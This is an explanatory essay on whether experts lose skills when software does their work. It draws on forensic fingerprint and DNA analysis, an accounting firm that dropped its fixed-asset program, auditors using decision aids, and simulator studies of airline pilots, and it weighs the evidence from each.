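In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what followed. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features of the print and searched the Bureau's AFIS, which returned 20 candidates. On 19 March he concluded that the print belonged to the fourth candidate, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed independent examiner also agreed. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI released Mayfield the next day.

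The FBI's databases held over 470 million fingerprints, according to the Inspector General. A database that large helps to find the right person, but it also makes the comparison harder, because it contains more prints that are similar enough to fool an examiner:

expected number of misleading prints = number of prints searched × chance that any one print is misleading

Suppose that one print in 50 million is similar enough to mislead an examiner. This figure is invented because, as AAAS points out, scientists have no sound way to estimate how many people could share a given set of features. An examiner who compared the ten fingers of one suspect chosen by detectives would have about a one in five million chance of seeing a misleading print. A database of 470 million prints would contain about nine of them, and the software would put them at or near the top of the list.

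Mayfield's print was one of these. As many as ten features of his fingerprint resembled Daoud's in position and in the number of ridges between them. The court's expert, Kenneth Moses, later said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight. Examiners who use AFIS therefore face harder comparisons than examiners who mostly checked suspects found by detectives. They could make more false identifications than their predecessors even if they were just as skilled.

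Ken Smith, a member of the panel that reviewed the case, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors by certified examiners. He told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. This fits the argument about large databases, but it doesn't show how much riskier searches are, because most errors would come from searches anyway if most identifications did.

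The error was avoidable even though the prints were similar. Green and his colleagues relied on five supposed features of the Madrid print that turned out not to exist on Daoud's finger. Green had marked seven features before the search, and none of these five was among them. Those parts of the print were blurred or ambiguous, and the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had read features of Mayfield's print back into them. The FBI laboratory later began requiring examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a candidate's.

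Some members of the panel blamed the examiners' faith in AFIS. The Inspector General rejected this explanation because the software had offered 20 candidates and ranked Mayfield only fourth, and because Green had searched at least seven other prints from the case without identifying anyone. This is good evidence that the examiners didn't blindly trust the ranking, but weaker evidence against the possibility that candidates seemed more plausible because they were on the list. AAAS adds that knowing Mayfield was Muslim improperly influenced the examiners, but this can't explain the first identification, because the list included no names and Green told the Inspector General that he knew only an FBI number and which finger the print came from.

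The case doesn't look like deskilling either. John Massey, who verified Green's conclusion, and Wieners, the unit chief who agreed with it, had both started as FBI clerks comparing sets of ten prints by hand. Massey did this before computer searches existed, making about 60 decisions an hour. Both men were wrong about Mayfield despite their long experience of manual comparison.

AFIS has since taken over the clerks' job, so new examiners can no longer start out in it. They may not have lost much useful practice, because the Inspector General found that comparing clean sets of ten prints only superficially resembles examining a smudged print from a crime scene.

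### Testing examiners without the list

A 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues gives a good measure of how well examiners compare prints without an AFIS. In it, 169 experienced examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Each pair showed one crime-scene print beside one known print, with no list or ranking of candidates.

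Only five examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers, but 85% wrongly excluded at least one matching pair. According to AAAS, they gave a definite answer on fewer than half of the matching pairs, and 14% of those answers were wrong. Seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again and repeated 30% of their false exclusions and none of their false identifications. An examiner's mistakes thus vary a good deal from one test to the next, so a study of deskilling would need many comparisons per person to distinguish a real decline from chance.

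The same kind of test could show whether examiners get worse after their laboratory switches to marking features with software, provided that researchers also tested a laboratory that kept marking by hand. Ulery's study can't show whether AFIS itself made examiners worse, because police had been using it for decades by 2011.

### How a DNA profile becomes a likelihood ratio

DNA analysts changed tools recently enough for researchers to ask them about it. For *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?* (2023), the sociologists Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach interviewed ten analysts at a large medical examiner's laboratory that had adopted probabilistic genotyping early. They also spoke to a defence lawyer and read ten court opinions.

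At that laboratory, an analyst swabs an object such as a knife handle, extracts the DNA and copies it many times. A machine then measures it at 15 locations where people commonly differ. At each location a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. They appear as peaks on a chart, and a higher peak means more DNA. (Someone who inherits the same allele from both parents has only one peak there.)

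The laboratory reports how strongly these peaks support one account of who left the DNA over another. It expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | an unknown person did)

For example, a bloodstain might clearly come from one person and have a DNA profile that the suspect shares with 1 in 1,000 people. If the suspect left the blood, the laboratory would certainly find this profile, so the probability of finding it is 1. If an unknown person left the blood, the probability is 1/1,000. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1 ÷ (1/1,000) = 1,000. The evidence is therefore a thousand times more probable if the suspect left the blood than if an unknown person did.

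Suppose blood has the suspect's DNA profile, which one person in a thousand shares, and 10,000 other people could have left it. About ten of them would share the profile, so with no other evidence the probability that the suspect left the blood would be only about one in eleven. Mistaking the likelihood ratio of a thousand for odds of a thousand to one that he left it is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It is one reason why analysts now report likelihood ratios and avoid the word "match".

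A DNA mixture is harder to interpret because the peaks don't show which alleles belong to the same person. Suppose two people have handled the knife, and one location has four peaks of equal height, A, B, C and D. Suppose also that each of these alleles makes up 10% of the alleles in the population, and that the suspect has A and B.

If the suspect contributed, the other person must have C and D. The probability that a random person has that pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If two unknown people left the DNA, the first could have had any of six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD) and the second the remaining two alleles. Each combination has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which makes 0.0024 in total. The likelihood ratio at this location is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or about 8. If the suspect's alleles had been the only ones present, the ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50.

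Weak results from several locations can combine into strong evidence, because the alleles at different locations are close to independent and the laboratory can multiply the ratios. Fifteen locations like this one would give a ratio of about 65 trillion. Fingerprint examiners have no comparable method that is ready for court. AAAS explains that the features of a fingerprint depend on one another, which makes it much harder to calculate how rare a combination is.

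Real mixtures are harder to interpret because an allele can fail to appear (drop-out), a stray one can contaminate the sample (drop-in), and the copying process can produce small false peaks (stutter). These errors matter most when there is very little DNA. Peak heights help, because two high peaks probably came from one person and two low ones beside them from another. But with three or four contributors, there are far too many possible combinations to work through by hand.

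### What the software computes and what the analyst decides

Probabilistic genotyping programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compute how well each combination of profiles explains the peaks, allowing for their heights and for copying errors. They then use these results and data on how common each allele is to calculate the likelihood ratio.

The analyst still decides how many people contributed to the sample and which peaks are false, caused by dust or an electrical surge. Someone must also choose the competing propositions. The likelihood ratio can differ greatly depending on whether the alternative to the suspect is a stranger or his brother. Afterwards the analyst judges whether the result makes sense, decides whether to run the program again, writes the report and may have to defend it in court.

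These choices can change the answer. The defence lawyer told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues about a case in which a defence expert disagreed with the laboratory about the number of contributors. The laboratory refused to rerun the calculation with a different number, although the software's developers accept that nobody can know the true number for certain.

The analysts gave two accounts of how much they needed the software, which seem to conflict but may both be true. Some called it "just a tool", like a calculator, and one said they could do the calculations by hand if they had thousands of hours. But analysts also said they could not complete most cases without it. A calculation that takes thousands of hours is possible in principle, but no analyst will do one to check a result.

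For many of these cases, though, analysts had little or no earlier skill to lose. Before the software arrived, they read the charts by eye and limited themselves to samples from one or two people. They now handle three- and four-person mixtures, often with tiny amounts of DNA, that laboratories would once have turned away or called inconclusive. Deskilling could affect only their work on the simpler mixtures they used to interpret themselves.

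Some DNA analysts could still spot a mistake by the software. One recognised at a glance that a two-person mixture came mostly from one contributor, which the program had failed to find. Laboratory rules didn't allow analysts to separate the profiles by hand, so the analyst told the program to start from proportions of 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50, which worked. Another described giving the program more time after noticing an implausible result, and admitted that a less attentive analyst might have accepted it. Checks like these give analysts some practice in reading charts.

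New analysts who have never had to interpret a mixture themselves in a real case may find it harder to notice when STRmix is wrong. The laboratory does train recruits through lessons from experienced analysts, oral exams and mock court testimony, and the defence lawyer said that they work through certain formulas by hand in their STRmix training. The interviews can't establish whether never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place, happens despite this training.

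Skill at reading charts also does not always protect against software errors. An audit of the source code of FST, a program developed in New York City, found that it removed some locations from its calculations without the analyst's knowledge, which led it to overstate the evidence against suspects. An analyst who worked out a simple case by hand might have noticed, but would probably have had no way to tell in a complicated one.

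The study did not measure skill, and its evidence comes from ten people at one laboratory. Those people expected lawyers to challenge them over who really makes the decisions, which gave them a reason to insist that they made the decisions themselves. In 2022, two years after the interviews, one judge in *People v. Wakefield*, a New York case about TrueAllele, argued that the person using such software is an analyst "in name only".

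### How much should depend on the examiner?

Niki Osborne, who studies cognitive bias at the New Zealand Institute for Public Health and Forensic Science, raises the worry about deskilling most directly in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*. She fears that AI tools will work well enough to be useful while "quietly eroding our ability to critically review" them. Requiring a person to approve the tools' output wouldn't help if that person had lost the experience needed to challenge it.

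Osborne builds on a 2024 report on human factors in DNA interpretation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report treats forensic work as a system in which people, tools, procedures and training affect one another. Osborne argues that AI becomes part of this system by changing what people notice and question. She therefore wants laboratories to ask both what AI can do for their staff and what their staff must still be able to do well.

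Her argument is sensible, but most of her evidence about lost practice is personal. She noticed she was handing more of her structuring and drafting to chatbots than she had intended. When she wrote the article, she was still interviewing and surveying forensic scientists about how AI affects their expertise.

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took almost the opposite view and called for forensic methods that need little or no human judgement. As AAAS recounts, PCAST hoped that AFIS could turn fingerprint comparison from a subjective method into an objective one. Software applies the same criteria every time, gives the same result whether or not a suspect has confessed, and works fast enough for researchers to test it on far more prints than people could compare. Dror and a colleague found that fingerprint examiners, by contrast, changed 17%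 of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

AAAS agreed that automation could bring large benefits but cautioned that AFIS could not yet do this job. Developers would first have to enable it to decide whether two prints share a source, or to calculate a likelihood ratio, and researchers would then have to test it on prints as poor as those in real cases. Until such a system exists, courts depend on examiners' skill.

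In *Artificial intelligence enables scale, consistency, and rigor in forensic identity inference*, Budowle, Newman and colleagues (2026) argue that conclusions from the same DNA data vary with analysts' training, confidence and biases, and that much of the best practitioners' knowledge stays with a few people. In their view, AI could organise the evidence and record why an analyst pursued one lead over another, so that others could check the reasoning and learn from it. If so, software might preserve expertise that would otherwise be lost when an expert retires.

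They mainly discuss genetic genealogy, which identifies an unknown person through distant relatives, and use probabilistic genotyping as a precedent. Some of them work for Othram, which sells this kind of analysis. They also say that AI should support expert judgement without replacing it. Consistency is a benefit, but a program with an error like the one in FST can repeat it in every case, whereas analysts working separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

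Waters (2026), in *Automating Junk Science*, questions whether some of these skills were ever sound. She uses firearms examination, in which examiners try to link bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun, to argue that automation has "masked rather than cured" the weaknesses of forensic methods. If examiners could never do this reliably, losing the skill would matter little, and adding an algorithm could make an unreliable conclusion look scientific. She wants courts to stop using such methods and, in the meantime, to demand more transparency and scrutiny. Her objection is weaker for fingerprint comparison, because the tests of examiners found few false identifications, though many false exclusions.

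None of these studies measured examiners' unaided skill before and after they adopted the software. For DNA, such a study would need mixtures simple enough to interpret by hand and a comparison group that hadn't adopted the software. That group is now hard to find because almost all major laboratories use the software for complex mixtures. Researchers could still compare analysts who learned to interpret mixtures by hand with those who trained later, but the two groups would also differ in age and experience.

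## Accountants who lost their software

Organisations seldom give up software that works, so researchers rarely get to see how experts manage without it. In 2015, however, managers at a Finnish company replaced a specialised accounting program with a more general one. The company's accountants then found they couldn't do by hand what the old program had done for them for years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) added more interviews and a model of how the accountants lost the skill.

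The company, which the researchers call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other businesses, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. The program, which they call FAMSyst, handled fixed assets, which are things a business keeps for years, such as vehicles, machinery and buildings.

### What the program knew

A business that buys a machine spreads the expense over the years of use, and each year's share is called depreciation. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can spread the same cost differently, and the accountant has to track the difference.

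Suppose a client buys a machine for €64,000, expects to use it for eight years, and writes off €8,000 a year in its accounts. Suppose also that the tax rules let the client deduct up to a quarter of the machine's remaining value each year. If it deducts the maximum, that is €16,000 in the first year, €12,000 in the second, and so on.

| Year | Written off in the accounts | Deducted for tax | Difference that year | Accumulated difference |
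|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | €4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

After three years the machine is worth €40,000 in the accounts and €27,000 for tax. The accountant has to record the €13,000 difference and start reducing it from the fourth year. If she forgets, the balance sheet and the tax report won't agree, and after several years it is hard to work out why.

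The arithmetic is simple, but she also has to decide how much to claim. A client with little taxable profit might deduct less than the maximum. If it deducts less than the €8,000 in its accounts, she keeps the rest "on the shelf" for a later year and reports it on an additional tax form. The law changed often, and the official guidance gave little practical help with the forms, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

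With FAMSyst, an accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The program calculated both sets of figures, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The accountant could press F1 for an explanation of how it had reached a figure.

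### After the program went

AccComp's managers dropped FAMSyst because they wanted all accounting in one central system. The new system had no fixed-asset functions, so the accountants had to do this work in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which FAMSyst had always recorded automatically. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, said "we kind of didn't even know" that it did this, or that anyone needed to. Another recalled that the people choosing the new system had left out some "luxury feature" without realising that it was the one that recorded these differences.

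AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the company's figures again. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

The accountants then began learning the work. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they copied its finished forms into Excel and tried to work out how the program had calculated the numbers. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also studied the tax rules and the program's manual, solved example cases together in workshops, and wrote instructions for one another. Managers required them to attend Chamber of Commerce courses. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues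 saw clear improvement, although they didn't test the accountants. Even the team leader, who had hated losing the program, saw some good in having to understand the work again.

### How reliance fed on itself

The researchers were asking accountants at AccComp about automation in general, not deskilling, when three experienced ones mentioned that they were struggling without FAMSyst. Between November 2016 and September 2020, the researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at AccComp (nine accountants, a team leader and three managers), two worked for FAMSyst's maker, and one worked for the national association of accounting firms.

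They built a model of four feedback loops from these interviews. They adapted it from a pattern the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem while weakening the ability to solve it properly. Drinking coffee to make up for too little sleep is an example.

Fixed-asset accounting at AccComp was slow and difficult. An accountant who does it attentively becomes more skilled, and the work eventually gets easier. The researchers call this the mindfulness loop. Handing the work to software makes it easier immediately, which they call the reliance loop. A company can use both, but software helps so much sooner that it tends to displace attentive work.

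The third loop begins when the accountants become complacent. Because FAMSyst was always right, they stopped following what it did and rarely pressed F1. They also stopped keeping up with the tax rules. One accountant, Amy, often tuned out during internal training because any change was already "thought out behind the software". They stopped checking the results too. When the tax office had a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in FAMSyst's answer. As their skill faded, they needed the program more. This growing dependence is hard to observe while the software is running, but it fits what happened afterwards, when the accountants pleaded for the same functions in the new system. The managers refused because they thought the accountants themselves should have the knowledge.

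Managers had become complacent too, which is the fourth loop. FAMSyst saved time and improved the company's performance, so they saw no reason to spend money on preserving a skill that nobody seemed to need. As a safeguard, one accountant, the "key user", attended outside courses and taught the others. But the others didn't have to attend those courses, and nobody checked what they knew. The key user was unhappy about losing FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, when the company most needed someone who understood the work.

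Nothing revealed the loss while FAMSyst was in use. Before the company had it, the tax office often queried mistakes, and each query would have shown an accountant something she had misunderstood. With FAMSyst, the mistakes and most of the queries disappeared. The accountants performed excellently with the software and never had to work without it. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that experts with AI assistants might fail to notice their own decline for the same reason. The F1 explanations may even have made things worse by reassuring accountants that they could always look up what they didn't know.

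The model is persuasive, but the researchers built it from the same interviews it explains. It contains no quantities, so it can't predict how long a skill will last or how much practice would preserve it. In November 2022 and January 2023, the researchers showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and recognised the problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers had chosen them partly for their interest in skill erosion and had sent them a summary beforehand. The practitioners' agreement also can't establish that complacency caused the loss at AccComp.

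### Did the accountants forget?

The case has an advantage over the surveys and opinions about digital forensics because the accountants had to work without their tool, and outsiders noticed the mistakes. But nobody had tested the accountants before the company adopted FAMSyst, so the only record of their earlier skill is what they and their managers remembered. The two reports also differ on how long the company used the program, which was over a decade in the 2018 report and seven years in the 2023 one.

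Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and one of them, an accountant, had never done this work before FAMSyst, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018). Her remarks show that she was Amy, who said they hadn't known that the program recorded the differences. Her quotation, the most striking in the case, may therefore describe never-skilling rather than forgetting. Sue provides better evidence of forgetting. She had been at the company for 15 years and had extensive experience with fixed assets, but said she now felt uncertain how to do the task. The team leader, John, who had also understood the work before FAMSyst, said that "the skills had eroded".

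The key user had also left, which could have turned a manageable problem into a serious one. Tax law had changed too, so even an accountant who remembered everything from before FAMSyst would have needed to catch up. And if the people choosing the new system had asked for a full list of the old one's functions, someone might have noticed the missing function before the tax agency did.

The case is therefore stronger evidence about the company than about any one accountant. AccComp could do this work without FAMSyst before it bought the program but not afterwards, whether because people had forgotten, had left or had never learned. The result is much the same for a manager whatever the reason. The case offers two or three credible accounts, but no measurements, to help answer whether experts lose skills through disuse.

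It is also an extreme case, because FAMSyst did the calculations, filled in the forms and supplied answers to the tax office's questions. A fingerprint examiner who uses AFIS still compares prints herself every day, so we shouldn't expect her to lose that skill nearly as fast as the accountants did.

### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers had predicted this kind of loss long before AccComp withdrew its program. In the 1980s the big accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a client's case, but they had largely abandoned them within about a decade. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions and reviews the evidence.

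The first four propositions concern when people rely on a decision aid, that is, let its reasoning and output influence their judgement. Inexperienced people rely on it most. Experienced people rely on it if the task is complex, they know the aid well and it seems to approach the problem as they would. All of this was true of Sue and FAMSyst.

The next two propositions concern the quality of decisions. A novice with an expert's tool may decide badly because she can't tell whether its advice makes sense. An expert should decide better with the tool than without it, if she stays involved. In the last two, Arnold and Sutton predict that long use of an aid will deskill its users and slow the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. They use "deskilling" for both lost skill and skill never acquired.

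Researchers have tested the propositions about reliance and decisions fairly often. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by Seow (2011) in which novices looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent fraud and error. Some worked through a fixed list of controls, while others had a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those with the fixed list missed more of the weaknesses it didn't mention, which looks like complacency rather than lost skill.

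There is much less evidence on experts who lose skills, because researchers would have to follow them for years. Sutton and colleagues rely mainly on the AccComp case and overstate it, writing that the accountants' knowledge had fallen to the level of "advanced novices". Neither original report measured anyone's level, and Amy had never been an expert in this work.

### Auditors tested without their systems

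Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are accurate. Large audit firms give them software that sets out the steps of an audit, and some firms' software leaves much less to the auditor's judgement than others'. *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008) compared auditors from three major international firms, who had about six years' experience on average. Working without their firm's software, the auditors listed the main business risks in an industry they knew. Those whose software normally gave them little help named more relevant risks than the others.

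Unlike the AccComp case, this study tested unaided performance. However, the auditors weren't assigned to firms at random, and a firm with a less directive system may also hire different people, train them better or give them more responsibility. The researchers tested everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the weaker auditors had forgotten the risks or never learned them. The auditors had only six years' experience, so many had probably trained on the system. The test also covered only declarative knowledge, not skill at finding the risks in a client's books.

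*Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2012 study by Stuart and Prawitt that compared auditors from two firms. Those from the firm with highly formalised procedures did as well as those from the less formalised firm on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex ones. If the first firm had hired weaker auditors, they would probably have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those were so easy that everyone did well. The result suggests that auditors need to exercise judgement to develop it, but the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the rest of a firm's culture.

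In a 2008 experiment, McCall and colleagues gave one group of learners a computerised system for looking up accounting knowledge, while another group searched printed materials. The first group did better during the course. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, the first group remembered less and performed worse. The participants were learning something new, so the experiment is evidence of never-skilling and doesn't show whether veterans like Sue lose skills they already have.

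Arnold and colleagues tested whether a better design could help. Over three days, 67 novice accountants used a decision aid to work through six simulated client cases. The researchers varied two features of the aid. Some participants had screens arranged the way experts organise the subject, and others had generic screens. Some automatically saw explanations matched to their growing knowledge, and others had to ask for them. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations brought the novices' understanding of how the subject fits together closer to that of experts.

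This is directly relevant to AccComp, where the explanations were good but accountants had to press a key to see them. But every participant in the experiment used some version of the aid, so we can't tell whether even the best version taught them as much as doing the cases by hand would have, or whether it would stop an experienced accountant from forgetting.

Not all the evidence supports deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) cite a study by Sayed which found that employees who used company-wide planning software did not lose skills. They also cite Orellana, who found that people who know less about a task may make up for it by knowing more about the system. This works well until managers remove the system, as they did at AccComp.

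### What audit firms say about AI

AI can take over more of an auditor's judgement than these older systems did. For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them at the four largest accounting firms. Seven were audit partners, and the rest were auditors, managers, technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional body.

The firms said they were limiting the risk by using AI for narrow, repetitive tasks and leaving decisions to auditors. At one firm, over 10,000 people in 14 countries used a platform whose AI could do an initial review of a large batch of documents, such as those for operating expenses, and pass its results to an auditor. Using the tools was generally optional, but managers who chose not to use one had to explain why. Some interviewees thought the skills used in such routine work could safely become obsolete. Seethamraju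 and Hecimovic found no explicit loss of competence so far, but several interviewees worried about early-career auditors.

One partner said that AI won't learn enough to be much use if firms give it only small, routine jobs. But if they give it work that requires a lot of judgement, the partner said, auditors will lose the experience they need to assess its results. The partner didn't offer a solution, and competition will probably push firms towards giving AI the work that requires judgement as the tools improve.

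Partners have an interest in saying that their firms have the risk under control, and nobody tested the auditors without the tools. The partners' reports of seeing no loss of skill are therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. AccComp's managers also saw no loss until they took FAMSyst away.

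## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airlines can safely find out how pilots manage without their software by switching it off in a simulator. They don't have to give it up, as AccComp did. The results matter for analysts because pilots, besides steering, have to interpret instruments, work out where the aircraft is and decide which reading to believe when two disagree.

Automation now does much of the work of flying a large airliner. An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates how the aircraft should turn, climb or descend and displays cues that a pilot can follow by hand. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg. Another system monitors the instruments and reports failures. The flight management computer and the monitoring system come closest to what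 forensic software does for an analyst, because they take over interpreting the data.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of position. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines whether the same pattern appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

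The study tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or flight director. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two switched off the flight director as well.

The pilots flew with three levels of automation. In the first, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In the second, they steered by hand, following the flight director, while the autothrottle controlled the power. In the third, they had neither autopilot nor flight director and set the power themselves. The flight management computer supplied the route in all three. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

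The table shows the share of assignments with at least one error. In a missed approach, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers tested the autopilot only during arrival, because they expected its results to vary little.

| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
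| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: line to the runway | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: angle of descent | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their hand skills reasonably well, though they were somewhat rusty. The differences during arrival and approach were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in speed during the missed approach was not. That phase is hectic, and pilots without the autothrottle also had to manage the engines.

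### Keeping track and finding faults

For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer. The pilots had to use VOR, a system of radio beacons on the ground, and retune their equipment as they passed each point on the route. They had all learned to do this but no longer practised it.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots made at least one error, but they could still work the equipment. Only one had trouble tuning a beacon, and only one had trouble flying to it. They did much worse at following the flight's progress and working out what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and four never set the final course printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and four read out an altitude from the chart but then failed to descend to it.

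The contrast with hand-flying skills looks smaller when the errors are totaled. Pilots made errors on 34 of 336 assignments (10%) without autopilot or flight director, and on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%) without the flight management computer. But the navigation errors were often far larger. Altitude errors in the navigation tasks averaged nearly 4,700 feet, compared with about 730 feet when pilots flew the arrival by hand.

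The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced three faults. The first made the pilot's altimeter lag, and the second skewed the heading indicator. The third blocked the airspeed sensors, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
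| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but many didn't follow up. Five never checked the lagging altimeter against the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the eleven who checked. With the airspeed fault, 15 pilots followed the false reading until a device shook the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots triggered the warning four or more times.

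These results fit deskilling, but Casner and colleagues had no scores from before these pilots began using automation and no comparison group without it. Diagnosing a false airspeed reading may always have been hard. Three of the 16 pilots didn't report considerable early training with puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have had the skill. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks but gave no advice. On a real flight, a second pilot might have caught some of these errors.

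### Pilots whose minds wandered

Pilots are supposed to follow along with the automation, for example by comparing each new course with the chart. Casner and colleagues suspected that following along preserves pilots' thinking skills. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated.

Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the autopilot flew, 12% when they steered with the flight director and 7% when they flew without either. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, when automation was meant to free them to plan ahead.

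Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (0.76), but they did not make more hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following the computer's work, so their skills had faded from disuse. The explanation is plausible, and something similar happened to the accountants who stopped pressing F1.

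A simpler explanation, though, is that pilots who daydream in a simulator may miss turns because they aren't paying attention, even if they have lost no skill. The researchers measured attention and errors in the same sessions, so they can't tell whether inattention or lost skill caused the errors. They also studied only 16 pilots, so the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A better test would assign some pilots to follow the automation closely for several months and then compare their unaided skills with those of other pilots.

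### Recent practice and misplaced confidence

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009) is less reassuring about hand-flying skills. Ebbatson gave airline pilots a demanding manual flying task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew poorly. Their performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, not on how much they had done so over their careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they held their speed, which Casner's pilots also struggled with most when flying without automation.

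This suggests that a long career doesn't guarantee that pilots keep their manual flying skills. But Ebbatson didn't assign pilots to practise, and those who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested randomly chosen pilots, scheduled by an airline, instead of relying on volunteers. They compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had flown about 15,000 hours each, over four times as many as the first officers, but had made 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

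After a missed approach, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and the pilots had to land by hand without a flight director. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the deviation allowed in a licensing test. On a measure of average error, the captains strayed more than twice as far from the ideal path as the first officers. However, the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their recent simulator sessions had focused on decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of everyday practice.

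The larger *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a similar landing, and its subtitle states that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Hand skills may therefore withstand disuse better than thinking skills but still erode.

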